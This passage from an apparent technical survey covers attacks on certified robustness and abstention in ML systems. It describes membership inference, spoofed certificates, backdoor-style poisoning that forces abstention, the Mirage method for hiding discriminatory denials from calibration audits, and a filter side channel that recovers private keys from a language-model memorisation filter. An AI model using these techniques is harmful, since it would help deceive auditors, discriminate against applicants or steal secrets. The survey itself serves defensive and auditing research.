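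They checked this explanation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The network was too small to fit the full set under certified training, so they kept a fifth of the images, which it could fit. The certified models then leaked more than the ordinary one, as the table shows for one setting. When they demanded robustness to larger changes, the fit got worse and the leak shrank again. The low figure for Fashion-MNIST is therefore no reason to expect certificates to be safe in general, since a certified model that fits its training data better might leak more.

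The table also gives a rough estimate of how much a coarser certificate would leak. Suppose the issuer of the Yale Face model published only whether an image passed at the fixed pixel change, and the attacker guessed "member" whenever an image passed with the correct label. The attacker would be right for 89.6% of members and 63.2% of non-members, an average of 76.4%, so hiding the exact number would not have reduced the leak.

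The same 38 people appear in the training and test images, so the attack identifies training photographs rather than people. Song and colleagues also chose the threshold that worked best and measured overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many members an attacker could identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The pass-or-fail rule would wrongly label 37% of non-members as members.

An issuer with sensitive training data can limit this leak by training the model with differential privacy. A certificate computed only from that model, the submitted input and fresh random noise is post-processing, so it adds nothing to the privacy loss.

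### What an attacker gains from the radius

A published radius can also help someone attack the prediction itself. The certificate marks out a region that contains no adversarial examples, so an attacker who sees it can avoid searching there. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, measured how much this helps. They compared an attack that uses the radius with several standard ones, including projected gradient descent (PGD), on models protected by randomised smoothing. The results for σ = 0.5 were:

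| Images | Median change, using the radius | Median change, PGD | Success rate, using the radius | Success rate, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.02 | 2.17 | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 91% | 92% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 1.14 | 2.05 | 63% | 82% |

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Averaged over two noise levels, the new attack reduced the median change by 11% on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure probably overstates the new attack's advantage, because each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, and PGD succeeded on more of them, perhaps including harder ones. The new attack was also faster, taking about 4.5 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 51 for PGD.

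The certificates are still true. On CIFAR-10, the median successful change was 56% larger than the certified radius. But an attacker who sees a radius of 0.64 can tell that a change of 0.6 will fail and that a change of 1 may be enough.

Withholding the radius isn't enough if the issuer still publishes the class probabilities. Anyone who knows p_A, p_B and σ can calculate the radius from the formula, and Cullen and colleagues found that their attack still beat the alternatives when they only estimated σ. They recommend releasing the label alone. An attacker could still train a substitute model and attack that, but it would take more work. They left testing how well this defence holds up to future work.

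Their attacker could also compute the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Someone with that much access can usually run the certification procedure too, so hiding the radius would do little to protect the issuer. Hiding it matters more when outsiders can only send queries, but the measured gains may not carry over to that setting.

### Spoofed certificates

An attacker may also want the wrong label to be certified, because people trust certified labels. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that the classifier mislabelled them and certified the wrong labels with large radii. In one example, the original image had a radius of 0.13 and the altered, mislabelled version had a radius of 0.24, so a user who compared the two would trust the wrong label more.

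Both certificates are correct. Every image within 0.13 of the original gets one label, and every image within 0.24 of the altered version gets another. The two regions can't overlap, so the images must be at least 0.37 apart. The theorem covers only changes smaller than the radius, and the attacker made a larger one.

People may still not notice a large change, because this kind of distance is a poor measure of what they see. A slight, smooth darkening of a large area can add up to a large distance, while a few obvious bright specks may add up to very little. Ghiasi and colleagues searched for smooth changes that kept the colour balance and moved the image far into the region the classifier assigns to a wrong label.

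On average, the spoofed certificates were not always larger than the genuine ones:

| Images | Noise σ | Mean radius, original images | Mean radius, spoofed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

At the two higher noise levels on ImageNet, a user who demanded an unusually large radius would have rejected many of the spoofed images and some genuine ones. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image to save computing time, so a more thorough attacker might do better.

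Certificates based on interval bounds had the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked a group of small CIFAR-10 models that certify predictions against changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value. On average, about 33% of the attacked images received a certificate for a wrong label, while only about 28% of the unaltered images received one for the correct label.

*Certified but Fooled!* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on ImageNet with smaller changes, confined to the parts of an image that matter most for its label. The spoofed radius was often at least as large as the original image's. The attack also worked on a large transformer that classifies images after a diffusion model removes the noise, though this system was harder to spoof than a single network or an ensemble. Making a system certify a specific wrong label was possible but more difficult.

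### Rounding errors that break the guarantee

Unlike spoofing, which leaves the theorem intact, rounding errors can produce false certificates. The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius, where none should exist.

They counted successes in two ways. Under the lenient rule, the size of the change had to be within the radius when computed with ordinary software, which also rounds. Under the strict rule, the true size had to be within it.

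| Target | Success, lenient rule | Success, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits (highest of 45) | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Neural network, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| Neural network, bound propagation | 2.6% | not tested |
| Randomised smoothing (highest rate) | 21.11% | not reported |

The rate should be zero for the first four rows. For smoothing, the stated chance of failure was 0.1%. The large gap between the two rules for linear classifiers suggests that many of the successes under the lenient rule come from rounding when the change is measured. Some of the errors are also as small as the 13th decimal place. An error that small doesn't matter to a user who wants to know whether a photograph is safe from visible tampering, but it is still a counterexample for anyone who relies on the certificate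 as a proof.

Jin and colleagues' solution is to replace each number with an interval certain to contain the true value, carry the intervals through the whole calculation, and publish the lower end of the final interval. With this method, the attack's success rate against random linear classifiers fell to zero under both rules. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not reliable, because the error grows with the number of calculations and depends on the data. They constructed a linear classifier that they could still attack after reducing the radius by 0.1.

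Rounding errors are a more serious problem for smoothing, where they can make a certificate false. Voráček and Hein built a simple classifier for a single pixel value and smoothed it with σ = 0.5. The procedure certified the label at 210/255 within a radius of 1.26, but the value 0, which is 0.82 away, gets the other label. Adding noise to a number and rounding the result leaves a trace of the original in the last digits, and their base classifier detects that trace. It can therefore easily tell two nearby inputs apart despite the noise, which the theorem assumes is impossible.

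An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, but a dishonest issuer could arrange it. Voráček and Hein proved that a classifier can have a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 known CIFAR-10 test images even though each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They compare this with the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software detected laboratory tests. The theorem behind the certificates also assumes that the base classifier treats every copy independently. A classifier that counts its calls and changes its answer after a million of them could get false certificates.

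Voráček and Hein's corrected smoothing procedure runs at essentially the same speed for images. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, it produced certificates very similar to the old ones. An auditor therefore has good reason to insist on the corrected version, and an honest issuer would lose little by adopting it.

Rounding can also undermine privacy guarantees. Voráček and Hein cite Mironov's 2012 finding that the last digits of noisy answers can act as a side channel, revealing what differential privacy noise should hide. An issuer of private statistics needs noise software that accounts for rounding.

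### Making certification fail

A system that trusts only certified predictions needs a fallback for the rest, such as a human reviewer or a simpler model. Lorenz and colleagues triggered the fallback by making certification fail. In one version, the attacker adds 1% more images to the training data, each with a small white patch in a corner and a random label, so the model can't learn a stable answer for images with the patch. After training, anyone who adds the patch to an input can usually prevent the prediction from being certified.

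For a digit classifier trained to be certifiable at a pixel change of 0.02, the share of certified predictions fell from 97.2% to 33.8% on images with the patch. It stayed at 97.2% on normal images, so routine testing wouldn't reveal the problem. An attacker who controls the whole training process, such as a dishonest supplier, can reduce the share on images with the patch to 14.6%. The largest drop across all the experiments was 95 percentage points.

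Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per input as

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. They estimate that a person needs about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an image. If running the model costs 1 unit and a reviewer costs 1,000, then raising a from 3% to 85% increases the average cost from 31 units to 851. An app store that sends uncertified programs to human reviewers would soon run out of reviewers. A self-driving car that couldn't certify its reading of a traffic sign would have to hand control back to the driver.

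At the largest pixel change tested, 0.05, the added images had a different effect. The model still certified 93.6% of its predictions on images with the patch, but its accuracy on them, averaged over the five settings, was only 8.8%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. Many of the certified labels must have been wrong, and those predictions would not have triggered a fallback.

Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing defences against planted triggers, but these had little or no effect. An issuer can limit the damage by checking where training data and purchased models come from, and by watching for sudden rises in the abstention rate. Keeping extra reviewers in reserve helps only against short attacks.

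### Larger models and cheaper certificates

Interval bounds have remained limited to small networks. None of the three certified training methods that Song and colleagues used scaled to the large network in their ordinary CIFAR-10 experiments. Cullen and colleagues tested interval bounds only on a four-layer digit-recognition network because the bounds take so much computation.

Smoothing works with any classifier, including the large transformer that Vo and colleagues attacked, but it takes a lot of computing. If one run of the model takes 10 milliseconds, running it on 100,000 noisy copies of an input, one after another, takes almost 17 minutes. An issuer could save time by processing many copies at once, but would still have to pay for all the computing.

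*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs less computation, the proxy certificate. In one version, the issuer does the heavy computation only for a small calibration set and uses the resulting certificates to decide when a lighter substitute is good enough. The guarantee is that failures are rare on average over test inputs, at a rate the issuer can set.

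An overall failure rate of 1% could mean a rate of 10% on a tenth of the inputs, and the user can't tell whether their input is in that tenth. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so an average over typical inputs may not apply to them. If the calibration set contains private records, the decision to issue a certificate depends on those records, and training the model with differential privacy wouldn't be enough to protect them.

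### Publishing, rounding or withholding the radius

Publishing the exact radius gives users the most information. They can compare it with the size of the changes they are worried about and set their own threshold. It also gives attackers the most help in finding small adversarial changes, and users may take a large radius as evidence that the label is correct.

**Rounding the radius** keeps the guarantee true only if the issuer rounds down. With steps of 0.25, a radius of 0.64 can be published as 0.5 but not as 0.75. How much of the guarantee the user loses depends on where the radius falls. A user whose input has a radius of 0.49 sees 0.25 and loses almost half. The benefit is uncertain because an attacker can submit slightly different images and note where the published value changes. Judging by the Yale Face figures, even a yes-or-no certificate can leak as much about membership as the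 exact confidence bound.

**Keeping the radius internal** protects best against outsiders who can only send queries, provided the issuer also withholds the class probabilities. However, users then can't tell a robust prediction from a fragile one. The issuer can compensate by sending uncertified cases to a reviewer, but if users see that the model abstained, they have effectively received a yes-or-no certificate. To prevent this, reviewed answers would have to look the same as automatic ones and arrive after a similar delay.

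An issuer who withholds individual radii can still publish the share of test inputs that the system certifies at a given radius. Lorenz and colleagues point out that this figure holds only while real inputs resemble the test data, and that an attacker with a planted trigger can make them differ.

How much of the certificate to show depends mainly on who will see it. A hospital could reasonably show its own radiologists the exact radius, with a note that it measures stability rather than correctness. A public service that screens uploads for banned images should keep the radius internal, because some of the people who would see it are trying to get past the filter.

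## Reporting confidence and abstaining when uncertain

A confidence score is supposed to show how likely a prediction is to be right, which a robustness certificate doesn't. If a model gives a patient a 0.9 probability of sepsis, a doctor would like to read this as a nine in ten chance that the patient has sepsis. The score takes almost no extra computation, because a classifier already produces a probability for every label. An issuer can use the score to decide when to give no answer.

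The usual abstention rule has one setting, a threshold t. The system returns the most probable label if its probability is at least t, and otherwise returns ⊥ to abstain. With t = 0.8, it returns a label with probability 0.9 but abstains if the highest probability is 0.73. Raising t lowers coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and normally raises the accuracy of the remaining answers.

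Some systems, including some language models, learn during training when to abstain, while others apply a threshold afterwards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of training language models to abstain comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to answer. An issuer may therefore lose little by using a threshold, which is a single number that an auditor can inspect.

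### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among predictions with a confidence of about 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To check this, an auditor takes N predictions with known true labels, sorts them by confidence into bins B₁, …, B_M, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

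ECE = Σ (|B_m|/N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, and 100 of them have a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.85. If 70 of the 100 are correct, the error in this bin is |0.70 − 0.85| = 0.15. The bin holds a tenth of the predictions, so it adds 0.015 to the ECE.

Because the ECE is an average, it can hide a serious problem in a small bin. An error of 0.5 in a bin with 1% of the predictions adds only 0.005 to the ECE, so auditors often look at the worst bin as well.

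A calibrated score can also be useless for abstaining. A model that reports 0.8 for every input and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser points out more generally that calibration alone can't correct a score that ranks cases in the wrong order.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw label scores (logits) by one constant before converting them into probabilities. Since the same constant applies to every input, it can't correct an error that affects only one group.

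### Why training records get higher scores

Models are usually most overconfident on the records they were trained on. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) attributes much of this to training labels. A label assigns 100% to the correct class and 0% to all others, and training pushes the model's output on each record towards those values. The model has not been trained on new records, so it usually gives them lower confidence scores.

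Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used this difference to build an attack. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's outputs differ between records it was trained on and new ones. The attack worked on classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon, including one for hospital discharge records, where being in the training data reveals that someone was a patient.

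Later attacks are often simpler. The attacker looks up the model's confidence in the record's true label and guesses "member" if it is above a threshold. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), a separate threshold for each class works better, presumably because some classes are easier than others.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) adjusts for how easy each record is to predict. The attacker trains many imitation models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it, and compares the real model's score on the record with the scores from each group. Scores are easier to compare on the scale ln(p/(1 − p)), where a confidence of 0.98 becomes 3.9. Suppose the imitation models average 4 with the record and 2 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 3.9 is then about six times as likely if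 the record was in the training data. If the record is so easy that both groups average 4, the attacker learns nothing from the same score.

High confidence doesn't always reveal members of the training set. In *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025), models that detect security flaws in code gave most samples confidence scores close to 1.0, so the scores barely separated members from non-members. The models' losses also overlapped heavily, with medians of 5.85 for members and 5.98 for non-members in one case.

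### Why hiding the score is not enough

If scores leak, an obvious remedy is to publish only the label. But an attacker can still find out how firmly the model holds on to that label:

- **Correctness.** The attacker guesses "member" whenever the label is right. If the model is right on 99% of its training records and 84% of new ones, the guess is correct for 99% of members and 16% of non-members, or 57.5% on average.
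- **Distance to the boundary.** The attacker alters the record until the label changes. Training records usually need larger changes.
- **Small variations.** The attacker shifts an image by a few pixels in several directions and counts how often the label stays correct.

The last two attacks measure robustness, the same property that made certificates reveal training photographs in the Yale Face experiment. They need more queries than a score-based attack, but *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) confirms that membership inference remains possible when a model returns only labels. *Leaky Students* (2026) shows that membership can also be detected using only the text generated by student language models, which learn from a teacher model with access to reference answers.

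Flattening the scores has a similar weakness if the model's labels stay the same. MemGuard, a defence that disguises the published scores, doesn't affect an attacker who uses only the labels. Label smoothing, a training method that replaces the 100% in each label with a lower value such as 80%, makes the model itself less sure. Chen and Pattabiraman report that models trained this way are still at high risk of membership inference.

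Their own defence shows that flattening can work if it is strong enough and starts in training. They train with much flatter labels and penalise confident outputs. When the model answers a query, they also replace its probabilities with those from a randomly generated input, keeping the original order of the labels. Across five datasets and nine attacks, the attacks' true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell by 94% on average, while the model's accuracy fell by 0.46%.

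However, the replaced probabilities no longer show how reliable the answer is. A user who sees 0.3 learns only which label came first. An issuer could still use the original score internally to decide when to abstain, but returning ⊥ would then reveal something about that score.

### What a single abstention reveals

Abstaining reduces the score to one bit, which shows whether the confidence reached the threshold. That bit can help reveal whether a record was in the training data, because a model may reach the threshold on a difficult record only if it trained on that record. More generally, *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (2025) found that a record's vulnerability to membership inference is strongly correlated with how hard it is to learn.

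Experiments from 2025 and 2026 generally compare attacks that use scores with attacks that use only labels, and none seems to have isolated what ⊥ adds on a trained model. The closest evidence is a simulation in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). It compared three outputs for a ten-class problem: all the probabilities, the probability of the true label, and the set of labels whose probability reaches a threshold. The attacker gained most from all the probabilities and least from the set, but the set still leaked information.

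When the threshold is above 0.5, Zhu and colleagues' set is equivalent to the output of a classifier that can abstain, though they don't describe it that way. Two labels can't both have a probability above 0.5, so the set contains either one label or none. In their simulation, the attack worked best at a threshold of 0.6. Thresholds close to 0 or 1 revealed almost nothing, because nearly every input then gave the same result.

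The size of the leak can be calculated from their distributions. In the main setting, a model trained without the record gives the record's true label an average probability of 0.5, and a model trained with it gives 0.6. With a threshold of 0.6, the first model returns the correct label 35% of the time and the second 53%. Otherwise both nearly always return ⊥. An attacker who guesses "member" only after a correct answer is right about 59% of the time.

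That attacker can't confidently identify anyone, though. A correct answer is only 1.5 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the true-positive rate is at most 0.15%. If the attacker saw the exact probability of the true label, the true-positive rate would be about 0.56%. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) notes that measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate also fits European and British legal guidance, where the test is whether someone is reasonably likely to be singled out. A network that overfits more than the simulated one could leak far more through either the answer or the probability.

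These figures are for one query. An attacker with many queries can alter the record step by step and note when the answer becomes ⊥. If the threshold is above 0.5, this happens before the label changes, because when two labels are equally probable, neither can exceed 0.5. Abstention therefore gives a label-only attacker a second boundary to measure, closer to the record than the one where the label changes. Nobody seems to have tested whether it reveals more.

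In the simulation, adding noise to the threshold reduced the leak, and enough noise removed it. But if the noise is redrawn for each query, an attacker can get around it by repeating the query, as with random denials in query auditing.

### Abstaining with a private model

As with certificates, training the model with DP limits the leak no matter how many queries the attacker makes. Releasing scores or abstaining below a threshold does not add to the privacy loss. If the issuer uses private records to choose the threshold, however, that choice must be counted in the privacy budget. Confident-GNMax needs noise in its check because it consults votes from teachers trained without DP.

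Some abstention methods, however, use extra privacy budget. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) point out that averaging several separately trained models, a popular way to get better scores, uses the private data several times. To keep the total budget at ε, each of M models can use only about ε/√M, which is about half the budget for each of four models. SelectiveNet has a similar problem because it trains for one level of coverage, so offering several levels takes several training runs.

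The recommended method needs only one training run. It saves intermediate versions of the model during training and abstains when too many of them disagree with the final model's prediction. The differential privacy guarantee covers the whole run, so using the intermediate versions adds no privacy loss.

DP also makes confidence less useful, as they show with an artificial dataset of 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. A model trained without privacy classified the distant point correctly. Models trained with DP at ε values of 7, 3 and 1 all got it wrong, and the smaller the ε, the more confident they were in the wrong label. A rule of abstaining when confidence is low would not have caught the error. It arose because DP limits the influence of any one record, and only one record contained information about that region.

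On real datasets, abstaining could restore accuracy to the level of a non-private model, but under strong privacy the system had to leave a considerable share of inputs unanswered.

### Making a denial look like caution

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a lender could make its model report low confidence for applicants the lender would rather not serve. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention. If the model instead abstains (returns ⊥), the lender can send them through a long review or ask for more documents until they give up, and its records show only a cautious system. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this "strategic abstention".

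Rabanser and colleagues first prove that such a model always exists. Their lemma states that, for any standard feed-forward network, someone can build a second network that gives the same outputs except in a chosen region, where it adds a fixed amount, zero or more, to each logit. The region is defined by a range for one or more input features, such as an age below 35 and a credit score below 600. The proof adds a few neurons for each of these features that produce a signal only when the feature is in its range. Further neurons combine the signals and carry the result to the output layer.

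The issuer lowers the confidence by adding to the logits of the wrong labels. For example, logits of 5, 1 and 1 give the first label a probability of 0.96. Adding 3.5 to each of the other two raises them to 4.5, and the first label's probability falls to 0.45. The first label is still the most likely, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would abstain.

This construction is clumsy in practice, because finer control takes more neurons. Rabanser and colleagues therefore developed a training method, Mirage, that achieves the effect with ordinary fine-tuning. Outside the targeted group, the model trains as usual. Inside it, training pulls the model's probabilities towards a target that is nearly even across the C labels, with a small bias γ in favour of the true one:

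- the true label gets γ + (1 − γ)/C;
- every other label gets (1 − γ)/C.

They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, by training a network to sort them into 20 broad categories and then making it uncertain about willows, which belong to the "tree" category. With γ = 0.15, the target probability is 0.15 + 0.85/20 ≈ 0.19 for "tree" and about 0.04 for each of the other categories. "Tree" remains the most probable label, so accuracy on willows stayed at about 92%, but almost any threshold would turn these predictions into ⊥.

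| Data and targeted group | Group's share | Overall accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Error in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in a rectangle | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100, willows | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |
| Faces, white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Loans, under-35s with low credit scores who want to improve a home | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
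| Census records, married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |

An auditor who checks only accuracy would find nothing wrong with any of these models. Comparing accuracy with confidence reveals the problem, because a model should be right 19% of the time when its confidence is 0.19, and this one is right 92% of the time. That is a gap of 0.73, but the measured calibration error in the targeted bin is 0.58, probably because the bin also contains images that were genuinely difficult for the model.

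The overall ECE on CIFAR-100 rose by 0.116, and the willows explain only a small part of that. They make up 1% of the images, so moving them from one bin to another can change the ECE by at most 0.02. The fine-tuning must also have changed the model's confidence on many other images. A more careful attacker might avoid this side effect, so the error in the targeted bin is a more reliable warning sign.

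Mirage also works on models that predict a number with a margin of error. In an artificial example, Rabanser and colleagues widened the margin over a chosen range of inputs and left it realistic elsewhere.

### Proving calibration without showing the model

A regulator could detect this by running the lender's model on test records, but the lender may refuse to hand over the model because it is a trade secret. If the lender runs the test itself, it can invent the scores. Confidential Guardian, the defence Rabanser and colleagues propose, avoids both problems with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a protocol in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement about hidden data is true. It has three properties:

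- **Completeness:** an honest prover can always convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** a dishonest prover can't get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The prover first has to commit to the hidden values, so that it can't change them halfway through. In this protocol, the lender holds each value x and a tag, and the auditor holds a key and a secret multiplier, with

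tag = key + multiplier · x.

The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. In a small example with a prime of 101, a key of 17 and a multiplier of 30, the value 2 has the tag 77. To pass the value off as 3, the lender would need the tag 6 (107 minus 101), which it can't compute without the multiplier. It could guess the tag here, but not with the huge numbers in a real protocol. The two parties can also add and multiply committed values without revealing them, which is enough to run a neural network.

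The audit uses a reference set of records with known labels and has three stages:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves, for each reference record, which probabilities that model produces.
2. The lender proves which confidence bin each record belongs to. Hidden totals track the number of records in each bin, their summed confidence and the number of correct predictions.
3. The lender proves whether the calibration error in every bin is below a public limit α. The auditor sees only whether the model passed.

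The cost depends mainly on the size of the model. Rabanser and colleagues report the time and data for each record on a laptop, with estimates for the image models. Multiplying by the size of their reference sets gives the cost of a full audit:

| Data | Time per record | Reference records | Total time | Total data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 0.033 seconds | 420 | 14 seconds | 0.2 GB |
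| Loans | 0.42 seconds | 9,000 | 1 hour | 25 GB |
| Census records | 0.73 seconds | 9,769 | 2 hours | 47 GB |
| Faces | 333 seconds | 4,741 | 18 days | 6,000 GB |

An hour of computing is no obstacle for a lender with a small model. Proving time is still an obstacle for larger models, although proofs are getting faster. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured an earlier system on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a 192-core machine, the system took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token output that GPT-2 had generated in less than a tenth of a second. *zkComposer* made the proof up to 6.84 times faster by splitting it into parts that a computer can work on at the same time. Even at that speed, the proof would take more than 200 times as long as generating the answer.

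None of the four vendors in *Beyond Training* (2026) offers such proofs, and the paper describes their overhead for the largest models as orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. However, auditors may not need a full proof for every record. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes FairZK, which uses aggregate figures to prove fairness statistics for models with tens of millions of parameters. A similar shortcut for calibration would help most with image models.

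### What the audit can miss

A simpler audit, in which the lender proves only that each score came from its model, would not detect the alteration. The lemma shows that the altered network is a valid network, and its low scores are exactly what it computes, so the proof would succeed. Proving that the lender trained the model honestly would be stronger, but Rabanser and colleagues consider this infeasible except for simple models.

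Individual predictions still need proofs after a model passes the audit. Without them, the lender could commit to an honest model for the audit and use another one for customers. Each applicant who receives ⊥ should therefore get a proof that the ⊥ came from the model that passed. This takes about 0.4 seconds for the loan model.

**The reference set has to include the affected group.** Mirage became steadily harder to detect as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted records from the reference set. Using a random sample of 500 CIFAR-100 images would save time, cutting the proof to 46 hours or less, but the sample would contain only about five willows. An auditor who suspects discrimination against a particular group can include more of its members and test their calibration separately.

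A lender that chooses the records can leave out the group it targets. If the auditor chooses them, it should use records the lender hasn't seen. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider who sees the test data beforehand can pass many cryptographic audits with a model that behaves badly on fresh data.

**Honest models can fail the audit.** Rabanser and colleagues suggest tolerating an overall ECE of perhaps 0.01 to 0.03. In their results, a limit of 0.03 would reject the honest model on three of the five datasets, even after temperature scaling, and accept the attacked model on the other two. The protocol tests each bin instead, which would catch all five attacks. But the worst bin's error is always at least as large as the average, so the honest CIFAR-100 model, with an ECE of 0.066, would fail at that limit too. They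 therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of manipulation.

The protocol measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but its direction would also help an investigator. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident, while Mirage makes the model underconfident. An additional check for bins where accuracy is well above confidence would be more specific to this attack.

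**A lender can also avoid detection by giving up accuracy on the targeted group.** Larger values of γ make the attack harder to detect, but also make it harder to separate the group from everyone else. Setting γ = 0 is more troubling. The target then gives every label equal probability, so the model's labels for the group are little better than guesses. Since its confidence is equally low, it looks well calibrated. On the loan data, the calibration error in the targeted bin fell to 0.025, within the suggested tolerance, and overall accuracy dropped only from 91.7% to 91.0%.

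Rabanser and colleagues argue that an accuracy audit would easily detect this version. It would if the auditor checked accuracy within the group, which fell from 94% to 51%, but an auditor who checked only overall accuracy might well miss it. The lender would have no reason to care about the wrong labels, because it abstains on these applicants and never shows them a label.

**Some uncertainty is real but avoidable.** If a lender collects little information about a group, its model will be unsure about the group's members, and a calibration audit can't flag this as an error. This can happen without bad intentions, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns that abstaining classifiers may defer disproportionately on certain groups. An auditor also needs to compare how often each group receives ⊥ and find out what happens to people afterwards. An abstention may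 do an applicant little harm if a reviewer decides within a day, but it may amount to a rejection if the review takes months, however well calibrated the model is.

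## Refusing or filtering on the basis of private data

When a lender's model returns ⊥, the applicant learns something about the model's confidence. Other systems withhold an output because it matches something in a private store, such as the training text, other users' earlier requests or a password. The person asking doesn't have that store, so they can't simulate the decision, and it reveals something about what the store contains.

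Suppose a filter blocks an output y exactly when y is in the store. If y appears, it is not in the store. If y doesn't appear, either the filter blocked it or the system didn't produce it. Let q be the probability that the system would produce y without the filter. Then y is always missing if it is in the store and is missing with probability 1 − q if it isn't, so its absence is 1/(1 − q) times as likely in the first case. For q = 0.5 the factor is 2, which is weak evidence, but for q = 0.99 it is 100.

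An attacker who answers "member" whenever y is missing has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 1 − q. To get reliable answers, the attacker has to raise q until a block is the only plausible explanation for a missing output.

### Filters that block memorised text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. To prevent this, some providers compare the output with the training data while the model is writing. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) describes an attack on a filter that checks each new token (a word or part of one). If the token would complete a sequence of a certain length from the training data, the system uses the most likely token that doesn't, so the user sees different text instead of a refusal.

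They found two ways to raise q. Some products let users switch the filter off, so the attacker can compare the two settings. If the model produces a passage with the filter off and something else with it on, the filter must have blocked the passage. When the filter is always on, the attacker writes a prompt that almost any capable model would continue with the passage. If the passage still doesn't appear, the filter has probably blocked it.

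Debenedetti and colleagues used this to find out when GitHub had collected the training data for Copilot, its coding assistant. They checked which pieces of code, added at different times to the popular open-source project tqdm, Copilot could produce with the filter on. Some code from before October 2021 got through, perhaps because the filter seems to look for approximate matches. All the code added after that date got through, which suggests that collection ended then. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cutoff. The filter's errors on individual pieces of code didn't matter much, because the date showed up as a sharp change across many pieces.

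Copilot's training data was already public, so the experiment harmed nobody. To test whether such a filter could reveal secrets, the researchers ran a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. They built a filter containing every 20-token sequence in the models' training data, then added 1,000 private keys of the kind administrators use to log in to servers. The keys were not in the training data, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

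The attacker starts from the standard opening line of a key file and extends it one token at a time. Once the attacker knows 19 tokens in a row, they can tell from the filter's reaction whether a guess at the twentieth is right. A single test was correct more than 99.9% of the time. With over 10,000 possible tokens, an error rate of 0.1% would leave about ten wrong candidates at each step. But a wrong candidate soon leads to a point where no next token matches, and the attacker can go back.

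The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using about 340,000 queries on average. The success rate was 90.3% for the smallest model and 89.8% for the largest, which makes sense if the information comes from the filter rather than the model. At one query a second, 340,000 queries take about four days, so a rate limit would slow a patient attacker but not stop them. Training the model with differential privacy wouldn't help, because the filter uses the raw data.

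The search works because the filter reacts to short pieces of a key. If it reacted only to complete keys, the attacker would have to guess a whole key at once, which is infeasible, but the model could then output all but the last few characters of a key. To prevent that, the filter has to react to partial keys, including ones the attacker has guessed.

### Filters that compare one user's queries with another's

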